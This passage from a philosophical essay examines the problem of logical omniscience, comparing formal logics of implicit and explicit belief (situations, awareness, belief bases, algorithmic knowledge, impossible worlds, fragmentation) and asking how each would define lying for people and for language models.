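A language model can do very little reasoning in a single forward pass, because its number of layers is fixed. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that can take majority votes. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC⁰ includes useful operations such as multiplication, division and sorting. But most researchers believe, though no one has proved, that TC⁰ doesn't contain everything in NC¹,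 a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) infers that, if they are right, a transformer can't evaluate tree-shaped expressions of every size in one pass. Formulas of propositional logic are tree-shaped, and working out whether such a formula is true under one given assignment is as hard as anything in NC¹, while checking whether it is valid means covering every assignment.

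Leaving out intermediate steps can also reduce accuracy in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. When they trained it to give the answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent.

Written reasoning removes the limit on depth. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result that transformers whose number of written steps is polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P. Such a transformer could therefore check validity in propositional logic if and only if P = NP. With no bound on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, but Church's and Turing's results apply to every program, so first-order logic remains undecidable for them. These results concern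 what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* reports a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the problems a transformer with a chain of thought can learn and then extend to longer inputs are all in TC⁰.

The same is true of people working with pencil and paper. If Maya tried to colour her map, she would discover within minutes that the map is impossible. So the set of consequences she can reach isn't fixed. It grows with the time and paper we allow her, and she had used neither when she spoke to her editor.

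### Omniscience as an idealization

Hintikka recognised the problem from the start, writing in *Knowledge and Belief* that we can't infer that someone knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from it, since he "may fail to see that p entails q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first response was to change the vocabulary. He didn't want to call a person inconsistent for missing a remote consequence, because in ordinary use the word suggests irrationality or dishonesty. He proposed calling the consequence "defensible" given what the person knows, and its denial "indefensible". Critics such as Roderick Chisholm objected that this treats a person's limitation as a fault in a proposition.

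Hintikka's worry about dishonesty is the one that matters for lying. Maya's statement is indefensible in Hintikka's sense, but she is honest. His vocabulary doesn't change which formulas with B are true, so a definition of lying that contains B¬σ still classifies her as a liar.

A more common defense is that omniscience, like the frictionless surfaces of physics, is a false assumption that simplifies a model without spoiling its results. Stalnaker argued in 1991 that this defense fails in an important range of cases. An agent who already believes every consequence of her beliefs has no use for deduction, and it makes no sense to describe her as computing anything. A model that assumes omniscience therefore can't describe how people reason.

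Whether the idealization leads to a wrong judgment about lying depends on the utterance. Ibbieta has a belief about where Gris is, and "Gris is not in the cemetery" follows from it so directly that assuming perfect reasoning does no harm. In Maya's case, the idealization implies that she lied, which is not even approximately true. One could restrict the idealized definition to sentences close to what the speaker plainly believes, but one would then need an independent way to identify those sentences.

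### Omniscience as a norm

Perhaps the logic describes what people ought to believe, and *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* gives an argument for this. Some deduction systems for first-order logic use only simple steps, yet can derive every consequence of any set of premises. If rationality requires each simple step, a perfectly rational person takes all of them and is logically omniscient.

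It isn't obvious that rationality requires each step. Even a simple step takes time, and someone who spent her life deriving "p or q", "p or q or r" and so on from p would not be a good example of a rational person. Parikh uses a similar chain to make a different point. In some series of sentences, anyone can see that each is equivalent to the next, but it is very hard to see that the first is equivalent to the last. The norm implies that anyone who believes the first sentence should believe the last, but it gives no reason to think that she does.

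Parikh also shows how an agent can break such norms. Carol gives probability 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y". An opponent who knows this can bet $3 on X and $3 on Y, each to win $7, and $2 against "X or Y", to win $8. If X or Y happens, he wins at least $7 and loses at most $5. If neither happens, he wins $8 and loses $6. Either way, Carol loses at least $2. Her probabilities are unwise, but she can still have them and accept the bets. Parikh calls them incoherent rather than inconsistent, because nobody could be in an inconsistent state.

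The norm doesn't help us decide whether someone lied. If Maya fell short of it, she didn't believe ¬σ although she should have, which makes her careless at worst. Lying depends on what she actually believed, so a defender of the norm still needs a second, weaker notion of belief to define lying.

### Omniscience as a description of implicit belief

The third defense is that B stands for implicit belief, the information contained in what the agent explicitly believes. The agent doesn't have to compute this information or be able to use it to answer questions, so closure is harmless. Awareness logic and belief bases, which the next section explains, develop this idea.

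Parikh's version applies even to animals. A dog digging for a bone counts as believing whatever is true in every normal situation in which its plan would succeed, such as that there is a bone where it is digging. These beliefs are closed under consequence by the same argument about sets as before, so the dog is logically omniscient. Parikh restricts the result to a single plan, since one person's plans can conflict. For example, someone might drive a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday, forget about it, and then arrange a meeting three days later that can't go ahead without him.

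A dog can be logically omniscient in this sense because its beliefs are part of an observer's description of its behavior. But lying requires the speaker to contradict something she believes, and her implicit beliefs include ones she has never thought of. Tom implicitly believes that the pharmacy is closed. If contradicting an implicit belief were enough for lying, he would be a liar, and so would every student who said "10 cents" hoping to be believed.

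Hawke and colleagues show that a person who thinks things through may not come to believe everything she implicitly believes, because drawing a conclusion can make her give up a premise. Suppose Mary has filled in her tax return with great care and knows that it has no mistakes. She also knows that her accountant is very reliable and has reported a mistake, and that if the return has none, his report is wrong. She hasn't connected these things. When she does, she reasonably starts to doubt her own checking instead of concluding that he is wrong, and so she no longer knows that the return is correct. If she tells her husband before making the connection that the accountant must be right, she isn't lying, even though she implicitly believes that he is wrong. She would be lying if she believed this explicitly, but thinking it through wouldn't have led her to that belief.

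### Topics, frames of mind and sentences

Hawke and colleagues call their version of the problem fundamental because it concerns only what knowing one thing involves by its nature, regardless of how well anyone reasons. Their answer combines topics with separate frames of mind. An agent knows φ in a frame of mind if the frame covers everything φ is about and φ is true at every world the frame leaves open. She knows φ outright if she knows it in at least one frame.

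The same conditions, applied to belief, explain several of the failures in the table. William had no belief about nuclear war because none of his frames covered the topic. Jones has the facts about Mary, Fred and the two cities in different frames. Tom has his belief about the pharmacy's hours in one frame and his belief about the day in another, so he doesn't believe that the pharmacy is closed, and the definition of lying no longer applies to him.

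Maya is a harder case. She understands every word of her statement, and ¬σ is true at every world, so she believes ¬σ in any frame that covers the whole map. If no frame covers it, she has no belief about σ at all, and her statement is bullshit. The account misdescribes her either way, and it has the same trouble with the host who has 113 guests. Hawke and colleagues grant that someone can understand what a prime number is and still not know that 113 is prime, but on their conditions the host knows it as soon as one frame covers both the guests and primeness.

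Parikh attributes logical omniscience to the idea that we believe propositions, understood as sets of worlds. People accept one sentence and reject another that is true in the same worlds. He therefore adds a second kind of belief, in sentences, for people who have a language. Each person has a finite stock of sentences she currently accepts and a procedure for deciding new ones, in which she checks the stock, tries to derive an answer with the resources she has, and perhaps looks at a watch or asks someone. She believes φ if she does what her plan prescribes for the case where φ is true. For example, Lois Lane has invited Clark Kent to dinner and he hasn't answered, so she plans to ask him about it when she sees him. When Superman lands on her balcony, she doesn't ask, because "I am seeing Clark Kent" isn't in her stock.

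Parikh briefly applies this to deception. A deceiver runs the same procedure as an honest speaker and then gives the opposite answer. Of all these proposals, this is the most useful for judging an utterance. Maya concluded from her procedure that the map works, and Tom concluded from his that the pharmacy is open. Neither lied, because both reported the result they got. The students who answered "10 cents" were honest for the same reason. They would have been lying only if they had first worked out "5 cents" and kept it to themselves.

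The proposal is also harder to apply than omniscience, because the result can depend on how long the procedure runs and, for a language model, on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The answer alone doesn't reveal the result. As Parikh says, if we already know that a speaker means to deceive us, we can infer that she believes φ from her statement that φ is false. Someone investigating a possible lie doesn't yet know whether the speaker means to deceive, and needs other evidence of what she had concluded.

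## Logics of explicit belief

Parikh describes his procedure for deciding sentences in words, but a formal definition of lying needs an operator. Here Eφ means "the agent explicitly believes φ", and Bφ still stands for implicit belief. The crudest way to define E is to attach a list of sentences to each world and say that the agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences on it. This removes omniscience but doesn't explain why the agent believes one sentence and not another. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that such a list doesn't help anyone discover the properties of an agent's knowledge. Less crude proposals each add an ingredient to the model, and Halpern and Pucella suggest a fair test for them, which is whether the person using the proposal can explain where that ingredient comes from.

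### Levesque's situations

Levesque wanted a notion of belief suited to knowledge representation systems, programs that store facts about a subject and answer questions from them. His logic replaces possible worlds with situations, which can make a basic sentence true, false, both or neither. "Not" swaps truth and falsity. A situation makes "φ and ψ" true if it makes both parts true, and false if it makes at least one part false. "Or" works the other way round. The agent has a set S of situations, and the clause is:

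Eφ holds if and only if every situation in S makes φ true.

Bφ holds if φ is true at every possible world that agrees with some situation in S. A world agrees with a situation if every basic sentence true in the situation is true at the world, and every basic sentence false in the situation is false at the world.

Take Tom, who believes that it is Saturday afternoon (a) and that if it is, the pharmacy is closed (if a then c), but hasn't drawn the conclusion. Reading "if a then c" as "not a, or c", we can let S contain two situations:

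| Situation | a | c | if a then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | true | true | true |
| s2 | true and false | neither | true, because a is false |

Both situations make Tom's two premises true, so he explicitly believes them. But s2 doesn't make c true, so he doesn't explicitly believe that the pharmacy is closed. He does believe it implicitly, because no possible world agrees with s2, and c is true at every world that agrees with s1.

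If the situations in William III's set make "England can avoid a nuclear war" neither true nor false, he has no explicit belief about it. He doesn't even explicitly believe that England either can or can't avoid one.

However, Tom's case works only because of s2. A situation that makes both a and "not a, or c" true must either make c true or make a both true and false. So anyone who explicitly believes the premises but not the conclusion must treat as possible a situation in which it both is and isn't Saturday afternoon. This is a strange belief state to attribute to Tom, who just hasn't put two facts together.

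Explicit belief in this logic is also closed under many inferences. For example, an agent explicitly believes a conjunction exactly when they explicitly believe both halves. Maya's statement σ says that three colours are enough for four countries that all border one another. A situation that makes σ true has to give each country at least one colour. With only three colours, two of the countries share one, so the situation also makes false the part of σ that says those two differ, and therefore makes ¬σ true. Since this holds for every situation in S, Maya can't explicitly believe σ without explicitly believing ¬σ. The logic, unlike KD45, does allow her to hold these contradictory beliefs.

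Levesque recommended this logic partly on computational grounds, but his result concerns sentences in conjunctive normal form, which are lists of "or" statements joined by "and". A program can quickly determine whether explicit belief in one such sentence guarantees explicit belief in another, because it only has to check whether every "or" statement in the second contains all the parts of some "or" statement in the first. Maya's ¬σ doesn't have this form, and rewriting it mechanically produces about 21 million "or" statements before any simplification.

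To apply the logic to a network, we would have to specify S. One could ask a language model about p and about not-p separately, and record "both" if it accepts both and "neither" if it accepts neither. But for any S, an agent who accepts φ and accepts ψ must also accept "φ and ψ", and a network's design does not guarantee that its answers will follow this rule.

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents and then proposed a different one. Its guiding idea is that an agent needs to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. The logic keeps ordinary possible worlds but adds an awareness set A(w), a list of sentences, at each world w. The clause is:

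Eφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible and φ is in A(w).

Explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. If Tom's awareness set contains his two premises but not "the pharmacy is closed", he explicitly believes the premises but not the conclusion, and he doesn't need to consider any contradictory situation.

Awareness removes closure, but an agent who considers at least one world possible must still have consistent explicit beliefs, because all of them are true at that world. She can't explicitly believe both p and ¬p, for example. The logic therefore can't represent an author who explicitly believes each statement in her book and also that the book contains an error.

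It also excludes Tom and Maya, at least as we naturally describe them. Tom seems to believe that the pharmacy is open, since he told his neighbour so in good faith. An awareness set can remove "the pharmacy is closed" from his beliefs, but it can't add "the pharmacy is open", because that sentence is false at every world where his premises are true. For Maya, we can leave ¬σ out of the awareness set, but σ is true at no possible world, so she doesn't count as believing it. If we let her consider no worlds possible, the first condition holds trivially for every sentence, and the awareness set becomes the crude list of beliefs again.

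We also need to know what belongs in the awareness set. According to Halpern and Pucella, economists usually start with a set of basic sentences the agent is aware of and include every sentence built only from those. This works for William, who had no concept of nuclear war. But Maya understands all twelve basic sentences about her map, so by this rule she is aware of ¬σ and explicitly believes it. We could exclude ¬σ from her set, but our only reason would be that she hasn't worked it out.

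Halpern and Pucella make a similar point with Alice, who can't tell whether a large number n is prime. If n is prime, a modeller who knows this can use a single world where n is prime and leave "n is prime" out of Alice's awareness set. The model then correctly implies that she doesn't know that n is prime. Intuitively, though, she should also consider a world possible where n isn't prime, and the model contains no such world.

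### A student who is aware of the answer

Recent work questions whether explicit belief should be defined as implicit belief plus awareness. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, treats this definition as the standard view and proposes an alternative. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, reject the corresponding definition of explicit knowledge because of cases like the following.

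A geometry exam asks whether angle x is 30 degrees. Two students have learned the three facts needed for the proof, so both implicitly know the answer. Student a has all three facts in mind. Student b isn't thinking of one of them, the theorem about exterior angles, so she never reaches the intermediate step that two other angles add up to 60 degrees. But she is aware of the sentence "x is 30 degrees" because it's in the exam question. On Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees, although she can't answer the question.

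Kubono and Tojo solve this by changing which worlds count. Two worlds look the same to a student if she is aware of the same basic sentences in both and those sentences have the same truth values. To have explicit knowledge of φ, she must be aware of φ, and φ must be true at every world she can reach by alternating two kinds of step: to a world that looks the same, and to a world that her information can't tell apart from the one she is at. Their model of the last step of the proof has three worlds, of which w is the actual one:

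| World | Two sides are equal | Two angles add up to 60° | Angles opposite equal sides are equal | x is 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | true | true |
| v | true | false | true | true |
| u | true | false | true | false |

At w, the students' information rules out the other two worlds, but at v it wouldn't rule out u. The worlds w and v differ only in the intermediate step, which b isn't aware of, so they look the same to her. She can therefore go from w to v and then to u, where x isn't 30 degrees, so she doesn't explicitly know that x is 30 degrees. Student a is aware of the intermediate step and can't go from w to v, so she does explicitly know it.

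Explicit knowledge is still partly closed under logical consequence. If a student explicitly knows φ, and ψ follows from φ by logic alone, she explicitly knows ψ as soon as she is aware of ψ. She also explicitly knows every logical truth she is aware of, so the new definition doesn't help with Maya. Kubono and Tojo say they aren't trying to cover failures like hers, and give the example of a chess player who knows all the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. Their logic also models knowledge, which can't be false, so it would need a different accessibility relation to cover mistaken beliefs.

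Kubono and Tojo explain being aware of a proposition as being able to refer to it or entertain it. A language model can process any string of tokens, so in that sense its awareness set might contain every proposition, and full closure would return. Kubono and Tojo also suggest that for a computer system, awareness could be the information currently in focus. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

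On this reading, the exam example fits language models rather well. The question always shows the model the sentence, as it does student b, so the deciding factor is whether the intermediate steps are there too, as they had to be in the experiments by He and colleagues. But the text can't be the whole awareness set, because a model can use information from its weights to answer "Darwin" when the prompt doesn't mention him. We have no list of the sentences that the weights add to the set.

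### Belief bases

Possible-worlds models take the worlds an agent considers possible as given. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objects that they don't say where these worlds come from, and computes them from stored sentences instead. A state consists of a list of the basic sentences that are true, together with a belief base for each agent. The clauses are:

- Eφ holds if and only if φ is in the agent's belief base.
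- A state is possible for the agent if and only if every sentence in her base is true there.
- Bφ holds if and only if φ is true at every possible state that fits the common ground, which is what all the agents take for granted.

In one of Lorini's examples, recast here with Tom and his neighbour as the agents, both men take for granted that if it is Saturday afternoon, the pharmacy is closed. The neighbour's base contains only "it is Saturday afternoon". Tom's contains the same sentence and "my neighbour explicitly believes that it is Saturday afternoon". Both men implicitly believe that the pharmacy is closed, and Tom also implicitly believes that his neighbour implicitly believes it. Neither man explicitly believes that the pharmacy is closed, because that sentence is not in his base.

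Explicit belief now has no closure properties. A base can contain "p and q" without containing p, or "p and q" without "q and p". Implicit belief is still closed under consequence. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini 2019) proves that the laws of implicit belief are exactly those that hold in all possible-worlds models, whatever the accessibility relation. So axiom K and necessitation hold, but D, 4 and 5 do not. For example, an agent whose base contains only p may consider it possible that her base is empty, and then she doesn't implicitly believe that she believes p.

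Consistency is therefore optional. Lorini's 2018 paper adds it as a separate condition, which requires some state in the common ground to satisfy everything in the agent's base. With this condition, Maya can't believe σ. Without it, her base can contain σ without containing ¬σ, which is the description we wanted. No state satisfies σ, so she implicitly believes everything, but this doesn't affect her explicit beliefs.

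Lorini intends the logic to help people design robots and conversational agents. A designer who writes the belief base knows exactly what is in it. A trained network contains no such list in its weights or activations. Some programs store notes as text and add them to a language model's prompt. These notes are a kind of belief base, but they belong to the larger program, and the model may ignore or contradict them. We could also make a list by asking the model about thousands of sentences and writing down those it accepts. That list would only record the model's answers, so we might as well define belief by the answers directly.

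### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, define explicit knowledge in this way. At each moment an agent has an algorithm A and some local data ℓ, the rest of the information available to her. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The clause is:

Eφ holds if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

"No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that she can't work out whether she knows it. Keeping the algorithm separate from the data is useful because two people can have the same information and process it differently. An expert and a novice at blackjack may have seen the same cards, but the expert has a better algorithm and so knows more.

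Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the name, this is a notion of belief, since an algorithm can answer "Yes" to a false sentence. The definition also doesn't require the answers to be logically coherent. Tom's algorithm can answer "Yes" to both of his premises and also to "the pharmacy is open". Maya's can answer "Yes" to σ and "?" to ¬σ. Both descriptions seem right, and neither needs contradictory situations or hand-picked awareness sets.

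Without constraints on the algorithm, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own, as Halpern and colleagues admit. One possible constraint is soundness. If a sound algorithm answers "Yes" to φ, then φ is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information, and if it answers "No", φ is not true in all of them. With a sound algorithm, explicit belief becomes implicit knowledge plus awareness, where the agent is aware of the sentences to which the algorithm answers "Yes" or "No". But soundness rules out mistakes, so it again excludes Tom and Maya, as well as every current language model.

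We can also describe what the algorithm does. Halpern and Pucella give an example from computer security in which an eavesdropper can take apart the messages she intercepts and decrypt those she has keys for, but can't break any code. Her algorithm searches for ways to extract a message using only these operations. From this description we can prove that she can't extract certain messages. Nobody has a comparable description of a large language model. We can inspect every weight, but usually the only way to find out how the model answers a question is to run it.

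Even so, algorithmic knowledge fits networks better than the other three constructions, because a network has both of its ingredients. The algorithm A consists of the weights and the program that draws tokens and reads off an answer. The local data ℓ is the text the model has been processing, such as its instructions and the conversation so far.

The framework can also represent written reasoning. Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds and assume that the algorithm finishes within one, but they let the modeller choose how long a round is. If a round is a single forward pass, every token the model writes changes ℓ, and the model's explicit beliefs can change as its chain of thought grows. If a round is a complete response, the model explicitly believes whatever it accepts after reasoning. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give opposite results for the same question, so researchers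 should specify the length of a round when they make claims about a model's explicit beliefs.

Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to be part of the agent's own state, which matters if A is a probe instead of the model's own answers. Their reason is that an agent could easily run an algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No", and for any sentence, one of the two gives the correct answer to whether she knows it. Yet we wouldn't say that she has an algorithm for deciding the question unless she knows which one to use. A probe is not part of the network's state, so it is evidence of the network's explicit beliefs only if the network itself uses the information that the probe reads. The probe's accuracy doesn't establish this.

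### The wording of the question

Algorithmic knowledge still doesn't represent how a question is worded, which matters for language models. A takes a formula as input, whereas a language model takes a string of words. A can give different answers for "p and q" and "q and p" because they are different formulas, but a basic sentence p is a single symbol. "Is the pharmacy closed?", "The pharmacy is closed, true or false?" and "The pharmacy isn't open, is it?" are all questions about p, and a model may answer them differently, in which case A(p, ℓ) has no definite value. One could give each wording its own symbol, but the logic would then treat the three questions as unrelated.

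Halpern and Pucella, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, consider algorithms that toss coins and can therefore answer the same question differently on different runs. They add the sequence of coin tosses, v, as an extra argument, so that fixing v fixes the answer. The probability that the agent explicitly believes φ is then the probability of getting a sequence that leads to "Yes". They prefer this to giving sentences probabilities in place of truth values, because the probability of a conjunction depends on how its parts are correlated. The same method handles the random draws by which language models produce text.

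We can treat wording in the same way by adding an argument c for the exact form of the question, including any remarks that come with it:

E_c φ holds if and only if A(φ, c, ℓ, v) = "Yes".

Suppose that a model answers as follows, whatever the random draws:

| Context c | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | No | Yes |
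| A statement to mark as true or false | No | Yes |
| A plain question from a user who adds that her teacher told her it is the capital | Yes | No |

With the context argument, each of these answers is a definite fact about the model, and we can use them to define stronger and weaker notions of belief. If belief requires a "Yes" in every context, the model has no belief about whether Sydney is the capital. If a "Yes" in one context is enough, the model believes both that Sydney is the capital and that it isn't, even though it never accepts both in the same context. Closure can also fail on the weaker notion, because a model that accepts p in one context and "if p then q" in another need not accept q in any.

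The logic doesn't determine which contexts to include, and there is no natural probability distribution over ways of asking a question, as there is over the outcomes of a coin toss. It is also debatable whether the user who mentions her teacher is rewording the question or giving the model new evidence.

The context argument is particularly important for lying. If a model believes whatever it answers "Yes" to, and we use the same answer as both its assertion and our evidence of its belief, it can never answer "Yes" to something it doesn't believe. With the context argument, we can test for the model's belief in one context and compare it with its answer in another.

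## Logics that allow contradictory beliefs

Nora saw the transfer from her brother, so she believes that he has repaid his loan. He told her that he hasn't, and she believes that too. BIC has no model of her, and removing axiom D makes her believe everything. Algorithmic knowledge can record both beliefs, since an algorithm can answer "Yes" to both a sentence and its negation, but it doesn't explain how one person can hold them. Logicians have proposed two explanations. Either Nora takes seriously a scenario in which both sentences are true, or she has two separate bodies of belief, each consistent.

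### Worlds where logic fails

The first explanation comes from *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989), first published in 1975. Omniscience follows from the clause for belief only if every world an agent considers possible is also logically possible. Hintikka thought people usually make this assumption without noticing, and he dropped it. Someone who hasn't worked out every consequence of her beliefs may have to consider scenarios that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction.

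Halpern and Pucella use a simple version of the idea that goes back to the logician V. Rantala. A model contains ordinary worlds, which obey logic, and impossible worlds, which need not. Each impossible world i has a list of sentences L(i), and any list will do. The clauses are:

- At an impossible world i, φ is true if and only if φ is in L(i).
- At an ordinary world, Eφ is true if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, whether ordinary or impossible.

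"Not" and "and" work as usual at ordinary worlds, but at an impossible world "p and q" can be true while p isn't. A sentence is valid if it is true at every ordinary world of every model.

Let p be "Nora's brother has repaid the loan" and q be "Nora's brother is at home". Suppose Nora considers only two worlds possible, i1 (with the list p, ¬p, q) and i2 (with the list p, ¬p, ¬q).

| Sentence | At i1 | At i2 | Nora's attitude |
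|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | believes it |
| ¬p | true | true | believes it |
| q | true | not true | leaves it open |
| p and ¬p | not true | not true | doesn't believe it |
| p or q | not true | not true | doesn't believe it |

Nora now has contradictory beliefs without believing everything. She satisfies axiom D in the form ¬E⊥, because she never combines the two beliefs. To describe someone who believes a contradiction, we would add "p and ¬p" to both lists. To describe Maya, we need only one impossible world, whose list contains her statement σ but not ¬σ. She then believes what she tells her editor and doesn't believe that it's false.

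In the last row of the table, Nora believes p but not "p or q". This result is less desirable, because anyone who understands "or" would infer "p or q" from p without hesitation. We could add "p or q" to the lists, but nothing in the model justifies doing so.

### What an impossible world could be

Hintikka didn't want to allow every list. He used Rantala's urn models, in which checking a sentence is like drawing individuals from an urn. To check "someone knows everyone", we look for a person we could draw first who knows each person we could draw second. The contents of the urn stay the same in an ordinary world, but in a changing urn some individuals disappear after a certain number of draws.

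Suppose there are two people, Kim and Lee. Kim knows both of them, and Lee knows only herself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because the only person Lee knows is Lee, who doesn't know Kim. Checking this sentence takes three draws. If Kim disappears before the third, Lee only has to know someone who knows Lee, and the sentence comes out true. So three sentences that can't all be true together are true in this urn: there are at least two people, someone knows only herself, and everyone knows someone who knows everyone. An agent who can't follow sentences that take more than two draws to check can't tell the urn from an ordinary world.

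Mark Jago, in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, objects that the agent in this model still believes every truth of propositional logic, because sentences like Maya's involve no draws and so behave normally in every urn. The number of draws is also a poor measure of ability. If a mathematician proves a theorem that takes ten draws, she can presumably follow ten. The model then implies that she knows every consequence of her knowledge that takes nine, including those unrelated to her theorem.

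Jago also criticizes Hintikka's earlier reply, that it is "indefensible" for someone to say that she doesn't know something that follows from what she knows. If the reply means that she would accept an argument for the consequence, it doesn't fit the logic, because some consequences are too long for anyone to read. If it only means that a proof exists, it is true but gives no reason to think that the logic describes knowledge.

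Max Cresswell suggested that impossible worlds are worlds where words like "not" and "and" have different meanings. A contradiction could be true there, just as "pigs fly" would be true if "pigs" meant birds. Jago replies that first-year logic students know the standard meanings and can easily spot a different one, so they could rule out all of Cresswell's worlds. They would then believe every logical truth, but their exam results suggest that they don't.

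The remaining option is to let contradictions really be true at some worlds while a weaker logic still holds there, as in Levesque's situations. Suppose Tom believes that it's Saturday afternoon, and that if it is, the pharmacy is closed. Under the weaker logic he must also believe that either the pharmacy is closed or it both is and isn't Saturday afternoon. Jago points out that most people who believed this would immediately dismiss the contradiction. Tom would then believe that the pharmacy is closed, which he doesn't. To avoid this, Jago says, we need "open" worlds, the arbitrary lists we started with, where no rule of inference holds.

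### Lists in disguise

Open worlds remove every form of omniscience, but they also make it unnecessary to have more than one world. Jago collects the sentences that are true at every world an agent considers possible. Any list of sentences defines an open world, so there is one where exactly these sentences are true. Replacing all the agent's worlds with this one leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Nora's two worlds reduce to a single world whose list, p and ¬p, is just a list of her beliefs. A model with one world no longer captures the idea that people learn by ruling out possibilities. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, adds that worlds where "anything goes" suit only agents who can't make even the simplest deductions.

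There can still be good reasons to use several worlds. Alice, who can't tell whether a large number is prime, should consider both answers possible, even though one of them is impossible. In Halpern and Pucella's recipe for such cases, we start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for every combination of answers about the k numbers she is interested in, and she crosses out worlds as her calculations exclude them. The impossible worlds are the wrong combinations that her calculations haven't yet excluded.

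This recipe never produces a world where p and ¬p are both true, but another of their recipes does. Suppose one rule permits female students to play a sport and another forbids female faculty to play it. A careless reader of the rules imagines a world for every combination of facts and adds whatever the rules imply. In the world where a woman is both a student and on the faculty, she is both permitted and not permitted to play. The reader considers this world possible because she hasn't looked at it closely.

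In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe ordinary mistakes. He imagines making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. It is implausible that he considered possible a situation in which his opponent couldn't move the bishop, or one in which moving it was no threat. He knew every relevant fact about the position but hadn't put them together.

### Belief after a few steps of reasoning

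In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper include the process of putting facts together in the logic itself. They want to describe agents who miss remote consequences of their beliefs but not trivial ones. They choose a set of inference rules and a number n, and count a consequence as trivial if the agent can derive it in at most n steps.

Requiring agents to believe all the trivial consequences of their beliefs brings omniscience back. Suppose that only single steps are trivial, and take any long proof from an agent's beliefs. She believes the result of the first step, so the result of the second is a trivial consequence of her beliefs and she believes that too, and so on to the end. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If an agent's credence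 never falls from one sentence to another that obviously follows, it can't fall over a long chain of such sentences.

So an agent who isn't omniscient must fail to believe something that follows in one step. Jago, in later work that Bjerring and Skipper discuss, accepts this but argues that it is never determinate which trivial consequence the agent misses, just as there is no definite point at which a series of slightly different colours stops being red. Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple program. It stores p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can apply one of these conditionals only once. The only trivial consequence of what it stores is p₂, which it does not store. It is determinate which consequence this program misses, so the reply seems decisive, at least for programs whose stores we can read.

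Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to describe what the agent could come to believe. They add an operator ⟨n⟩, where ⟨n⟩Eφ means that she believes φ after some chain of at most n steps. An expansion of an impossible world keeps everything on its list and may add sentences that the rules derive from the list in n steps. An ordinary world already contains all its consequences, so its only expansion is itself. The clause is:

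⟨n⟩Eφ is true if and only if we can choose an expansion of each world the agent considers possible so that φ is true at all of them.

They prove that the steps add up. For example, if she can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, she can reach q in four, because combining them takes one more step.

This logic treats Tom and Maya differently. Tom doesn't believe that the pharmacy is closed, but he is one step away from believing it. Maya is much further from believing ¬σ, because a proof has to go through different colourings case by case. For a small n, she doesn't believe that her statement is false and couldn't easily come to believe it.

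Bjerring and Skipper's logic fits Nora less well. She is one step away from believing "p and ¬p", and if the rules allow anything to follow from a contradiction, she is two steps away from believing anything at all. The modeller can prevent this by choosing weaker rules. But when Nora notices the conflict, she will probably stop believing her brother, and the logic can't represent this because its expansions only add sentences.

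The number of steps may also be the wrong measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) notes that it isn't clear how well the length of a proof corresponds to how obvious its conclusion is. For a language model, we would have to choose the rules as well as n, and decide which layers or tokens, if any, count as applications of those rules.

Bjerring and Skipper's test for a competent agent is whether she can immediately answer "yes" when asked about a trivial consequence. They point out that the question itself can prompt her to draw the inference. A "yes" is therefore evidence for ⟨n⟩Eφ, not for Eφ. Likewise, a language model that answers correctly may have reached the conclusion only because somebody asked.

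### Separate bodies of belief

The second explanation of Nora's beliefs is that they are fragmented. On this view, an agent has several bodies of belief, called fragments, and the situation determines which one guides her. Elga and Rayo credit this idea to Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, and to Stalnaker.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she's the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it. It would be misleading to say simply that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, or that he doesn't. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table, where each row pairs a kind of situation with the information he can use in it.

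In terms of worlds, each context c has its own set of worlds, all of them ordinary. The clause is:

E_c φ is true if and only if φ is true at every world in the set for c.

If every set contains at least one world, each fragment is consistent and closed under consequence. Nora's table might look like this:

| Context | What Nora believes |
|---|---|
| Thinking about the transfer she saw in the app | He has repaid the loan |
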